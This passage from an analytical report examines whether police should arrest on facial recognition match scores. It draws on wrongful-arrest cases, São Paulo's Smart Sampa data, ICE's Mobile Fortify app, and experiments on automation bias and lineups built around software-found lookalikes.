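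The argument therefore depends on an accurate match and a suspect who is dangerous now. Few of the documented wrongful arrests fit this description. In the Williams case, police requested a face search five months after the theft and arrested him fifteen months after it. A detective could have asked him where he was on the day of the theft without causing a harmful delay.

Police can also take steps short of an arrest, such as watching a suspect while a colleague checks an alibi, or looking up the person's other photographs, which takes minutes. Haste makes the remaining human check less useful because people rely more on the software when they are short of time, as the title of *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) indicates.

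### Most crimes go unsolved

According to FBI figures, American police typically solve fewer than half of reported violent crimes and fewer than one in five property crimes. A detective with dozens of open theft cases will never investigate most of them properly. If a high-scoring match were enough to close a case, more thieves would face charges, and detectives would have more time for cases without a picture of the suspect.

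The evidence that face recognition reduces crime is limited. Peterson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that its benefits "have yet to be measured and weighed against the existing risks". In *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*, Johnson and colleagues (2024) compared cities with and without the technology, using data from 268 cities between 1997 and 2020. They found that police use of it was associated with lower rates of serious violence, including homicide. This is the broadest study of the question, but cities that buy face recognition may change their policing in other ways at the same time. The study also did not compare departments that arrest on a score with departments that investigate first, so the benefit it found could come entirely from giving investigators better leads.

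Skipping an investigation may also save less than it seems to. Prosecutors need proof beyond a reasonable doubt to convict, so someone usually has to collect the other evidence anyway. Arresting first mostly means the suspect waits in jail while they do it.

Wrongful arrests also cost money. Suppose skipping five hours of investigative work at $100 an hour saves $500 per match. The $300,000 Detroit paid Williams would cancel the savings from 600 matches. If 3% of those matches were wrong, they would include 18 wrongful arrests. Most wrongfully arrested people never receive such a sum, but they then bear the losses themselves.

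### A score is more consistent than a hunch

Software returns the same score for the same two photographs and settings, regardless of how tired the officer is or where the suspect lives. An auditor can rerun the comparison years later, which is impossible with an officer's suspicion. Human discretion also has a poor record. *Smart Sampa samba em seus erros* (Miguel, 2026), a column on face recognition in São Paulo, cites a Brazilian study which found that police were up to four times as likely to stop Black people as white people.

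Consistency is an advantage, but the same score does not always mean that a match is equally likely to be right. In a hypothetical example from NIST, a match above the same threshold had a 98% chance of being right for a man and 69% for a woman. People also decide which image to search with and whose photographs go into the gallery. If police have arrested more people in one neighbourhood, its residents will be overrepresented among arrest photographs, and even perfectly consistent software will match them more often.

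Consistency can even make an error worse. A camera system that gives a high score to an innocent man who looks like a fugitive will probably do so again whenever he walks past, until someone corrects the record, whereas an officer who makes the same mistake once may not repeat it.

### Probable cause as a success rate

Some legal scholars think that probable cause should depend on how often police are right. In *Putting Probability Back into Probable Cause* (2009), Max Minzner argued that judges should consider an officer's past success rate when deciding whether to believe the officer's latest prediction. A prediction from an officer who was right in nine of ten earlier searches would deserve more trust than one from an officer who was usually wrong.

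Ric Simmons extended this approach to software in *Quantifying Criminal Procedure* (2016). He argued that algorithms could judge suspicion more accurately than police do, so that fewer innocent people would face stops and searches. To use them, courts would have to state probable cause as a number, which US courts have declined to do. If they set it at 60%, for example, a match with a 97% chance of being right would pass, and one with a 31% chance would fail even if its score was high.

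This is the best legal argument for the score because it replaces a vague standard with one that police can fail to meet. It also requires a record that police departments rarely keep. A department would have to independently investigate a few hundred matches above its threshold and count how many were correct. If 190 out of 200 were correct, the true success rate would probably lie between about 91% and 97%. A large department could realistically do this, but it would have to keep investigating before making arrests, at least until it had measured the rate.

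The department would then have to decide which matches to count together. The success rate could be 95% for all matches but much lower for blurred images or for women. The department also couldn't treat every guilty plea as a success, since an innocent person might plead guilty to get out of jail.

Simmons himself did not think an accurate prediction was always enough. He wanted courts to make sure that algorithms do not rely on improper factors such as race. He also held that suspicion must concern the particular person, so if an algorithm does not account for individual circumstances, police and judges must combine its result with facts about them. A face match points to one person but does not show whether that person was in another state at the time of the crime, which the police could find out.

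### Delhi's 80% rule

The Delhi Police have come closest to treating a high score as sufficient for an arrest. In 2022 the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, published the force's replies to a right-to-information request. The police wrote that they treated matches above 80% similarity as positive results and matches below 80% as false positives that required corroborating evidence. This implies that matches above 80% needed no corroboration, though the replies do not show how often officers made arrests on that basis.

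An 80% threshold means little without its false match rate. Amazon's software gave scores of at least 80% to all 28 of its false matches with members of Congress, and the same threshold could be much stricter or much looser in Delhi's software.

The best-known accuracy figure for Delhi comes from 2018, when the police told the Delhi High Court that their system was 2% accurate in tracing missing children. That suggests the system performed very poorly at the time, but the figure covers only children, whose faces change quickly, and does not show how often the system matched strangers. It is unclear whether the 80% rule still applies in 2026.

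### Mobile Fortify

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which photographs a person's face, searches government databases and returns a name and immigration details. According to Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, ICE officials told the committee in 2025 that they regarded a match as a "definitive" finding about a person's status. Thompson said that an agent could ignore evidence of US citizenship, even a birth certificate, if the app indicated that the person was not a citizen.

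If that account is right, the policy is harsher than letting police arrest on a score without searching for other evidence, because it lets an agent disregard evidence the person is presenting. The arguments from speed, cost and accuracy don't support that, because reading a document takes seconds.

Nobody has published the app's error rate in the field. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported on an Oregon case in which agents scanned the same woman twice and the app returned two different names, both wrong. The case shows that a "definitive" match can contradict another one from the same app, but a single case cannot show how common such errors are.

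More officers may soon have such tools. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that checks immigration status. Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) identifies the app as the ICE Task Force Module and says the plan covers over 1,200 local police departments in 32 states. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reports that some local police already had an ICE face recognition app by June 2026.

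Raw Story gives the size of the database as 250 million. At a false match rate of one in 100 million, a search for someone who is not in the database would return an average of 2.5 strangers. The app's real false match rate could be higher or lower, but in a database this large, even a very low rate can produce false matches.

### Smart Sampa

São Paulo has published much better figures. Its Smart Sampa programme compares faces on the city's cameras with photographs of people whom courts want arrested. *Relatório de Transparência*, the city government's first report on the programme, describes what happens after the software finds a similarity of at least 90%. An operator from the municipal guard compares the faces, watches the video and checks that the warrant is still active. If these checks support the match, guards stop the person and check again. If they confirm the match or cannot rule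 it out, they take the person to a police station, where police establish the person's identity, using fingerprints if necessary.

The city later raised the minimum similarity to 92%. Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Segundo Relatório de Transparência* covers the following six months:

| Outcome | 21 Nov 2024 – 21 May 2025 | 22 May – 22 Nov 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People stopped | 1,246 | 1,334 |
| Formally arrested | 1,153 | 1,198 |
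| Released on the spot | 11 | 7 |
| Released at the station: outdated warrant | 53 | 88 |
| Released at the station: faulty records | 6 | 5 |
| Released at the station: wrong face match | 23 | 36 |

Over the year, 59 of the 2,580 people stopped, or 2.3%, went to a police station because of a wrong face match. Some of the people whom guards released on the spot, or whose records were faulty, may also have been misidentified, and counting all of them would raise the figure to 3.4%. So the match was right in roughly 97% of stops, about the rate a defender of the score would hope for.

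Wrong face matches rose from 1.8% of stops in the first period to 2.7% in the second, although the city credits the higher threshold with significantly reducing false positives. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the city was adding thousands of cameras at the time. Still, these figures are no evidence that the change made stops more accurate.

The city also says that nobody was arrested because of a face recognition error. This is true only because the city counts an arrest from when police confirm the person's identity and the warrant. By then, the 59 people had already been taken to a police station. The first report lists possible causes of such errors, including identical twins and siblings, poor reference photographs, and people carrying no valid identity document.

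Outdated warrants caused more than twice as many mistaken detentions as misidentifications did. Half of the 141 cases involved unpaid child support. Miguel describes a man who was already serving his sentence outside prison when guards handcuffed him at a health clinic over a warrant from 2018. The city put a video of the arrest on YouTube, where colleagues saw it while he was applying for a job as a driver. A court awarded him 5,000 reais. The software had recognised him correctly, so even a perfect score would not have prevented the arrest.

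The programme has kept growing. By October 2026, the city had counted 3,629 recaptured fugitives, 6,850 arrests of people caught in the act and 50,000 cameras, according to Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Smart Sampa já mandou 3.629 foragidos de volta à prisão*. A "prisonometer" outside the control centre displays a running count of the people jailed (Malay Mail, 2026), but there is no such count of mistakes. The Prefeitura de São Paulo lists only two transparency reports on the programme's website, and the second ends in November 2025. A year later, police opened an inquiry into failures in the programme after restricted data had been exposed online for about 11 months, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Polícia de SP abre inquérito para investigar falhas no Smart Sampa* (2026).

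Smart Sampa is the best evidence that police can act on high scores and usually find the right person. But an operator reviews every alert, so its results don't show how well a score alone would work. More importantly, the cameras look for people with warrants, so police can use fingerprints to check within hours whether a match is right. When police search for an unknown thief, fingerprints taken at the station can prove that the man in custody is Robert Williams, but they can't show whether he is the thief unless the thief also left prints.

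### When the case would succeed

When police don't know who the suspect is, a high score alone could justify an arrest only if the software's false match rate had been measured for images like the probe image and people like the person it matched. That rate multiplied by the size of the gallery would have to be small compared with the chance that the culprit is in the gallery and the software finds him. The picture would also have to show the culprit committing the crime, since a correct match with a bystander isn't evidence of guilt.

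These conditions are easiest to meet when only a few people could have committed the crime. Suppose a camera films a theft in a locked warehouse that ten employees can enter, and there is a 95% chance that one of them is the thief. If facial recognition software matches the thief 90% of the time and wrongly matches one innocent person in 1,000, a matched employee would have about a 99% chance of being the thief. The same software would be useless as grounds for an arrest if police searched a million licence photographs, because it would return about a thousand innocent people.

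Even then, police should arrest before investigating only if waiting is dangerous. They would have to consider any exculpatory evidence they already had, and start checking the match as soon as the suspect was in custody, so that an innocent person could go home within hours. An agency that wanted to make this a general rule would also have to publish how many of its matches turned out to be wrong. An arrest on the score could be justified if a killer is likely to strike again, the image is clear and the list of possible suspects is short. In a five-month-old shoplifting case with a blurred picture, police have time to investigate first.

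## How a score changes the judgement of the person who checks it

A person reviewing a face match already knows that software picked this face out of thousands or millions, and often sees its score or at least its rank. This knowledge can lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, or to stop looking for such evidence. Police are most likely to act on a match with a high score, so if high scores make reviewers less critical, the review protects innocent people least in those cases.

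### Two errors and their possible causes

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias can produce. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice without taking account of information that contradicts it, as when a detective arrests the man the software returned although his phone was in another state at the time of the crime. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a detective drops a good suspect because his face did not come up in the search. Omission errors mostly let culprits escape, but they can also hurt innocent people if police stop looking for anyone else once they have a match.

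Researchers have proposed several reasons why people follow a machine's judgement. Doing so saves effort, since comparing dozens of faces feature by feature is tedious. People may also see a computer as more authoritative than a colleague, or have too little time to check. They may feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites studies in which automation weakened people's sense of control and responsibility.

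These explanations make different predictions. If people defer to authority, a computer's answer should sway them more than a colleague's. If they are saving effort, they should get worse at telling faces apart, because they look less closely. If they feel less responsible, having to answer for the decision should make them more careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that found it did.

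People can also err in the opposite direction, by ignoring a tool's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when the tool is known to be more accurate than they are. This is called algorithm aversion. Some people knowingly give up accuracy to keep some control. Researchers have mostly found aversion in forecasts, such as how well a student will do, and automation bias in tasks like diagnosis, where someone could in principle find out the truth. A face match is more like a diagnosis, but *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reviews earlier research in which people also overturned correct decisions by face recognition software. The same reviewer can therefore accept false matches and reject correct ones, because they can't tell which are which.

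### How a label changes the standard for a match

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) reports an experiment whose results counted against the explanations from both authority and effort. The researchers asked 376 volunteers in Maryland to rate pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certainly different people to certainly the same person. One group saw only the faces. The other groups also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from a human, depending on their group. Each pair carried the label "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from that of the faces.

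The label shifted ratings by a full step on the scale. Volunteers put less trust in people's ability to identify a face than in a computer's, but labels from both sources had the same effect. Any earlier answer seems to influence the person checking. This matters when a second person confirms a match knowing what the first one concluded, as in the Williams case.

The volunteers still looked at the faces, and they were as good at telling matching pairs from different ones with labels as without. But the labels changed how much likeness they required before they called a pair a match.

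A "same person" label can make a reviewer's approval weaker evidence of a match, even if the reviewer sees the faces as clearly as before. Suppose, as an invented example, that each pair of pictures gives the reviewer an impression of likeness that averages 0 for two strangers and 2 for the same person, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A reviewer who accepts every pair above 1 will approve 84% of correct matches and 16% of false ones. If the label lowers the reviewer's threshold to 0.5, those figures rise to 93% and 31%, and the likelihood ratio of an approval falls from about 5.3 (84/16) to 3 (93/31).

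Police reviewers see only faces that the software has selected, so in effect every face reaches them labelled "same person". Requiring less likeness in that situation can be reasonable, because if the software is good, a face it returns is more likely to be the right one. But a detective who then treats the reviewer's approval as independent confirmation of the match is mistaken, because the reviewer partly relied on the software to reach it.

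Telling people to disregard the label may not help. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that participants in an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann followed the labels even though the researchers had told them not to. The labels were right for 60% of face pairs, wrong for 20% and undecided for the rest.

Labels have more influence when faces are hard to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found this for faces partly hidden by masks. A cap and a shadow across the face, as in the pictures of the Shinola thief, may well have a similar effect.

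Time pressure also makes people rely more on software. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports an experiment in which 129 people saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. They judged whether each pair showed the same person, saw the decision of simulated software, and then answered again. The software was right about 72 of the 78 pairs, and the researchers told participants how accurate it was. It improved their accuracy most when they had only two seconds. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell at all three time limits.

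This test was harder than the task most police examiners face, because the pictures had disappeared by the time participants answered and nobody could look again after seeing the software's decision. The software made only two errors at each time limit. A first version of the experiment, which used faces that proved too easy, found the same pattern, but the effect was not statistically significant. The result applies best to an officer who must decide whether to stop someone walking past a camera.

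### Random scores and random biographies

The experiments with labels tested the effect of a verdict, but police software often shows a number. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested whether a score would sway people even if it was meaningless. Their sample was 149 American adults recruited online, after they excluded seven who guessed the study's purpose. Each participant played a forensic examiner and compared a surveillance picture of an armed robber with three candidates. The researchers had found the candidates by searching the web for similar-looking men, so all three were presumably innocent. They randomly assigned each man a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84, which appeared beside him.

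| Random score | Mean similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of accusations |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

On average, participants rated a man as about one point more similar to the robber when his score was 98 than when it was 84. But the score made no difference to whom they accused. Of the 110 people who named a culprit, 38 chose the man with the highest score, 35 the man with the middle score and 37 the man with the lowest.

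This is odd, because one would expect people to accuse the man they think looks most like the robber. Perhaps the score influenced the numbers participants gave, but they did not trust it enough to accuse someone because of it. The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. With 110 accusations, the true share for the top score could plausibly be between about 26% and 43%.

In a second task, the same participants looked for a robber among three other men, and the researchers attached random biographical details instead of scores. One man had earlier convictions for similar crimes, one was in prison during the robbery, and one had served in the Coast Guard. The details had little effect on the ratings, which were 3.53 for the man with convictions, 3.22 for the prisoner and 3.14 for the Coast Guard veteran. But they had a large effect on whom participants accused. Of the 84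 people who named a culprit, 43 (51.2%) chose the man with convictions, 22 (26.2%) the prisoner and 19 (22.6%) the veteran.

The task was to judge whose face matched. A man who has committed robberies before may be more likely to be the culprit than a veteran, but an examiner who lets a criminal record influence the judgement will report the result as a finding about the face. A detective who also knows about the record will then count the record twice, a danger Stewart and Kukucka point out.

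Twenty-two people accused the prisoner, who could not have committed the crime because he was in prison at the time. The researchers suspect that these participants noticed that he had been in prison but not when, and so took his alibi for a sign of guilt. A tired detective could make the same mistake.

The experiment has serious limits. The participants were lay people who saw only one culprit and three candidates in each task. When the researchers later asked them to judge six statements about the candidates, only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes. Inattention usually weakens an effect, so attentive people might have responded more strongly, but they might also have noticed that the prisoner had an alibi. The man with the score of 98 always came first, which may explain some of his advantage in the ratings. The men were all white in the task with scores and all Black in the task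 with biographies, while 69% of the participants were white. The biographies may have affected accusations more than the scores did simply because people find faces of another race harder to compare.

The culprit was also missing from both lists, so every accusation was wrong. In real searches, a score of 98 usually deserves more trust than an 84 from the same software, and someone who relies on the score will often be right. The experiment shows that a worthless score can sway people, but it doesn't show that reviewers would do better without scores.

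The best evidence on professionals comes from fingerprint examiners, who, like face examiners, work from a ranked list that a computer returns. Stewart and Kukucka describe a study in which Dror and colleagues (2012) secretly shuffled such lists before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one.

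The order of the list alone influenced these examiners. The ranking can therefore still bias an examiner who knows it but ignores the scores, as Michigan's examiner did in the Williams case. Some fingerprint examiners now want to hide the score and shuffle the list.

### What London officers did with live alerts

Between June 2018 and February 2019, London's Metropolitan Police tested live face recognition in busy streets and at a shopping centre. The software compared passers-by with a list of wanted people and raised an alert at a score of 0.55 or more. Officers in a control room, often a van, then compared the two pictures and decided whether colleagues should stop the person. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six of these trials from beginning to end for their report, *London Met Police Trial of Facial Recognition Tech Report 2*.

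Officers had the chance to act on 42 alerts. They rejected 16 and believed 26. Four of the people they wanted to stop disappeared into the crowd, and officers stopped the other 22. They were supposed to accept a match only "on the balance of probability", meaning that it was more likely right than wrong, but 14 of the 22 people they stopped, nearly two thirds, were the wrong person.

Green cites this study as evidence that police judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were. That ratio compares the 26 alerts officers believed with the eight that proved correct, so it counts the four people who got away as false matches. It is fairer to say that eight of the 22 stops were correct, which still means officers were wrong about most of the people they stopped.

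Officers became more critical over time. They believed the first seven alerts, six of which were wrong, then rejected 16 of the 35 that followed. Early briefings may have encouraged their initial trust. Officers heard that an alert was never enough by itself, but one briefing also described the software as "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". On the street, officers found out within minutes whether they had been right, because the person they stopped showed identification or gave a fingerprint.

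The way the police organised the work favoured stops. When officers in the van disagreed, their practice was to intervene. They sometimes radioed a description to colleagues on the street while still discussing the match, and those colleagues tried to stop the person every time. In the last trial, street officers had handheld devices that showed them the alerts directly, partly so that they could provide a second check. They never rejected a stop that the control room had ordered, and they often made stops that it had decided against, so the second check added stops without protecting against false matches. Of the five stops they decided on themselves, two were right and three were wrong.

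These officers sometimes doubted the computer's matches, including correct ones. In one of the eight correct stops, the control room had rejected the match, but street officers stopped the person anyway. In another, officers in the van were starting to think the two pictures showed people of different ages, but a colleague had already run out and caught the right person. Nobody checked the identities of the people whose matches officers rejected and did not pursue, so some of them may have been wanted too.

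Fussey and Murray list the score for each alert in the last four trials, so one can compare the officers' judgement with the software's own:

| Score | Stopped, right person | Stopped, wrong person | Lost in the crowd | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 or higher | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 15 |

If the officers had stopped everyone with a score of at least 0.61 and nobody else, they would have stopped seven people and been right about at least six. They would also have missed at least two people on the list, whose matches had scored only 0.56. This cutoff was chosen after the results were known, and there were few alerts, so it might not work as well again. Still, the result supports the earlier conclusion that a strict threshold can prevent more false matches than a person comparing two pictures.

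A false match in London usually cost someone a few minutes, because police could establish on the spot who the person was.

### When people resist the computer

The strongest evidence that people can catch a computer's mistakes comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. Staff need a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation if the software rates the risk that a child will have to leave home at 18 or higher. For more than a year, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. This let De-Arteaga and colleagues compare decisions on correct and incorrect scores without the ethical problem of showing staff wrong scores deliberately.

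The staff were more likely to depart from a score when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the software flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to drop, but only 57% of those it had flagged by mistake. The difference was larger when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. Later events supported these choices. After investigating, social workers offered services in more than half of the cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

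This is evidence that human review is useful, but it is less reassuring for people whom software wrongly flags. The staff were good at noticing danger that the software had missed, but much worse at dismissing false alarms. They still investigated 57% of the cases that the software had wrongly flagged. Below the highest scores, they showed no clear tendency to correct scores that were too high, which is the same kind of error as a false face match.

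The staff also had advantages that a face examiner lacks. They had heard the call and could read the family's records, including the data that the software had got wrong. Many had learned to make these decisions before the software existed. A face examiner has only the two photographs that the software already compared. The detective who receives the match is better placed, because they can look up where the suspect was at the time of the crime.

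Dutch police officers also showed some independence. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 officers short descriptions of a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, the officers chose between two places to intercept the fleeing suspects, one of which a simulated AI system recommended. The researchers had already interviewed other officers to help work out which place an experienced officer would choose, such as the one near the motorway after a cash machine robbery.

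Officers trusted advice more when it fitted this professional judgement, and the more they trusted it, the more likely they were to follow it. The researchers conclude that officers do not trust AI blindly but follow it when it confirms what they already thought. However, the difference in trust was fairly small, and officers had a fair amount of trust even in advice that went against their judgement. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their trust in such advice at 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one, compared with about 5.3 for advice that agreed with them. The study did not test whether officers could spot errors, because neither place was objectively correct.

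This independence may not carry over to face recognition. A detective looking for an unknown thief usually has no opinion about the man the software returns, so the match doesn't contradict anything he believes. If the man turns out to have a record for theft, the match fits what the detective would expect of a thief. Based on the Dutch results, a detective should find such a match especially easy to believe, and the participants who accused the man with earlier convictions behaved this way.

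Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, whose work Selten and colleagues discuss, also looked for automation bias among people making public decisions and did not find it. Their participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. In a second study, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of the prediction's source. The researchers did not find this pattern in a third study, with 1,345 civil servants. That study took place shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm that authorities had used to check childcare benefits, which may have made the civil servants more cautious.

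These results fit those of Howard and colleagues better than they might seem to. In both experiments, advice from a computer had no more influence than advice from a person. But participants who judged a teacher could weigh the prediction against other evidence, while those who judged faces had only the faces and the label.

Explanations do not seem to help people decide when to trust software. They made no significant difference to the Dutch officers. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared retired police officers with lay people who used predictive policing software, and gave them explanations in text, pictures or both. The combination made the retired officers trust the software more but did not improve their decisions. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) describes appropriate reliance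 by police as neither stubbornly rejecting a system's advice nor complacently accepting it. An explanation that increases people's trust in the software without helping them judge its advice therefore moves them towards complacency.

Even when people overrule an algorithm, they may make the outcome worse. Green cites research on American judges who use software to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. These judges often override recommendations to release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Reviewers' own bias could likewise limit how well human review corrects biased face recognition.

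### Who answers for a false match

Laboratory experiments provide little evidence about responsibility, because a participant who accuses the wrong man harms nobody. Police officers have something at stake, but they may be able to pass the blame on. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, argues that police can avoid accountability by using AI, whether or not they mean to. Vagle calls this an "accountability sink", an arrangement in which nobody has to answer for the harm done.

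Vagle's main example is Angela Lipps, whom officers arrested at her home in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota. She had never been to North Dakota and had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges. West Fargo police admitted to "a few errors", including relying on a partner agency's use of AI. The software's manufacturer responded that trained police must independently corroborate its results.

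The case shows how several organisations can each blame another, but it is weaker evidence of automation bias. Vagle writes that the arrest rested entirely on the software's error, but also that it is unclear how much corroboration the police attempted. Without knowing what the officers looked at, we cannot tell whether they trusted the match too much or did not bother to check it. The essay also draws on research about chatbots that flatter their users, which has little bearing on software that returns a list of faces.

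Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they let an agency promote an algorithm as better than people and, when it fails, blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. That person usually has little say over the software or the working conditions. Detroit's police chief likewise blamed the detective in the Williams case.

Green also cites the Williams case as an arrest based solely on a face match, which leaves out the other people who accepted the match before the arrest. With so many people involved, each could assume that someone else had checked it properly or would later. This danger seems more plausible in police work than one officer trusting a computer too much, though no experiment has tested it with a chain of people like the one in Detroit.

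### When a reviewer catches the error

Reviewers are best at catching obvious mistakes. London officers rejected alerts that had matched a person with someone of a different gender or ethnicity, or a very different age. Better software makes fewer of these mistakes, so the false matches that remain will increasingly be close lookalikes, which people also find hardest to tell apart. A visual check is therefore likely to catch a smaller share of the errors as the software improves.

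Other information makes a much bigger difference. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had information besides the score, and they used it. A detective who learns that a suspect was at work when the crime happened does not need to be good with faces to recognize a false match. Without such information, even an alert and well-meaning reviewer cannot reliably tell a false match from a correct one.

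Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. London officers usually found out within minutes. An examiner who sends a lead to another police force may never hear the outcome, and can repeat the same mistake for years while growing more confident. Training may not make up for this lack of feedback, since Green cites evidence that automation bias can persist after training.

Finally, a reviewer has to be able to overrule the system easily. The hotline staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop the cases with the highest scores, yet they dropped about a third of them. In the London van, one officer's doubts could not prevent a stop if a colleague believed the match. That may be acceptable when the result is a short conversation in the street, but if the result is an arrest, police should treat a disagreement between reviewers as a reason to wait and look for evidence that doesn't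 depend on the two pictures.

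## How evidence gathered after a match stops being independent

Police who have a face match usually look for more evidence before they arrest anyone. They may show photographs to a witness, ask a colleague to compare the faces, or check whether the suspect has a criminal record. Such evidence adds little if it would often turn up against an innocent person whom the software matched by mistake.

If the gallery consists of arrest photographs, police have arrested everyone in it at least once, so a person matched by mistake will have a criminal record too. If all the photographs come from one city, most people matched by mistake will also live fairly near the crime scene. A record and a nearby address therefore do little to distinguish the culprit from a lookalike, but a detective who learns of both may feel that the case is getting stronger.

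### A lineup built around a lookalike

A photo lineup seems like a better check because the witness has usually seen the culprit. American police typically show six photographs, one of the suspect and five fillers. If all six people fit the witness's memory about equally well, a witness who guesses will pick a filler five times out of six. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* explains that good fillers draw mistaken picks away from an innocent suspect, but that this protection fails when the suspect stands out.

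A false match can make the suspect stand out, as follows:

1. The software searches the gallery for the faces most similar to the culprit's.
2. If the culprit is not in the gallery, the best match is an innocent lookalike.
3. Police choose fillers who resemble the lookalike, because he is now the suspect. They tend to resemble the culprit less than he does.
4. The witness compares the six faces with a memory of the culprit, and the lookalike fits best.

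The ACLU makes this argument in a lawsuit on behalf of Robert Dillon, a Florida man arrested after a "93% match". Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, said of witnesses shown such a lookalike in The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025): "Of course they're going to pick him."

Such a pick can add little. In the earlier example, a candidate had a 31% chance of being the culprit, or odds of 0.45 to 1. If witnesses pick the culprit 80% of the time and an innocent lookalike 60% of the time, a pick is only 1.33 times as likely for the culprit as for the lookalike (0.8/0.6). The pick raises the odds to 0.6 to 1 (0.45 × 1.33), or a chance of about 38%.

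A detective who treats the pick as independent evidence will reach a very different figure. If an innocent suspect does not stand out, witnesses might pick him only 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio would then be 8, and the detective would put the chance of guilt at 78% when the suspect was probably innocent.

More witnesses don't solve the problem. If a second witness with the same error rates also picks the suspect, the chance that the suspect is the culprit rises only to 44%. Even 44% is too high, because a lookalike who fools one witness is more likely to fool the next.

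A witness's failure to pick the suspect is more informative than a pick. It happens 20% of the time when the suspect is the culprit and 40% of the time when the suspect is a lookalike, so it halves the odds that the suspect is the culprit and lowers the probability from 31% to 18%. Police who hold a lineup after a face match should therefore give a rejection more weight than a pick.

### An experiment with lookalikes

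The 60% in this example is invented. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people pick a lookalike that software has found. One of the researchers is Michael King, the expert witness in the Williams case.

In one experiment, 104 people recruited at the University of Notre Dame studied a photograph of a "culprit", then had to correctly sort eight more photographs into four of him and four of other men. After a one-minute break, they saw a lineup of six photographs, one at a time, and said whether each was the man they remembered. Some lineups included a new photograph of the culprit. Others instead included the man whom face recognition software rated most similar to him in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 arrest photographs. The other five photographs, known as fillers, stayed the same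 for each culprit.

The last column below applies the results to the candidate who had a 31% chance of being the culprit before the lineup:

| Suspect in the lineup | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Picked nobody | Chance of guilt after a pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% | – |
| Lookalike from 500 photographs | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 75% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 74% |
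| Lookalike from 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 55% |

The average cosine similarity between the culprit and the lookalike rose from 0.18 in the smallest gallery to 0.41 in the largest. When the lineup contained a lookalike from the largest gallery, participants picked someone almost as often as when it contained the culprit. The lookalike received about a third of all picks, roughly twice the share he would have received if he had been no better a match than the fillers.

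These results are less bleak than the invented example. Participants picked the culprit 2.7 times as often as the lookalike from the largest gallery, so a pick was still some evidence. The ACLU overstates the problem when it claims in its lawsuit that a lineup "merely repeats" the match. A real witness may also remember things the camera missed, such as the culprit's height or voice, though a photo lineup is a poor test of those memories.

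Real lineups could easily be worse, however. Michigan's gallery was about 2,000 times as large as the largest one here, so it probably contained much closer lookalikes. Argueta and colleagues also chose fillers who resembled the culprit, whereas police who choose fillers to resemble the suspect may end up with a lineup that protects him less.

The experiment was small, with eight culprits, and all the photographs showed Black men. In the 104 lineups that included a lookalike from the largest gallery, participants picked him 21 times, so the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 29%. That gallery also came from a later version of the photograph collection, so its size may not explain the whole increase.

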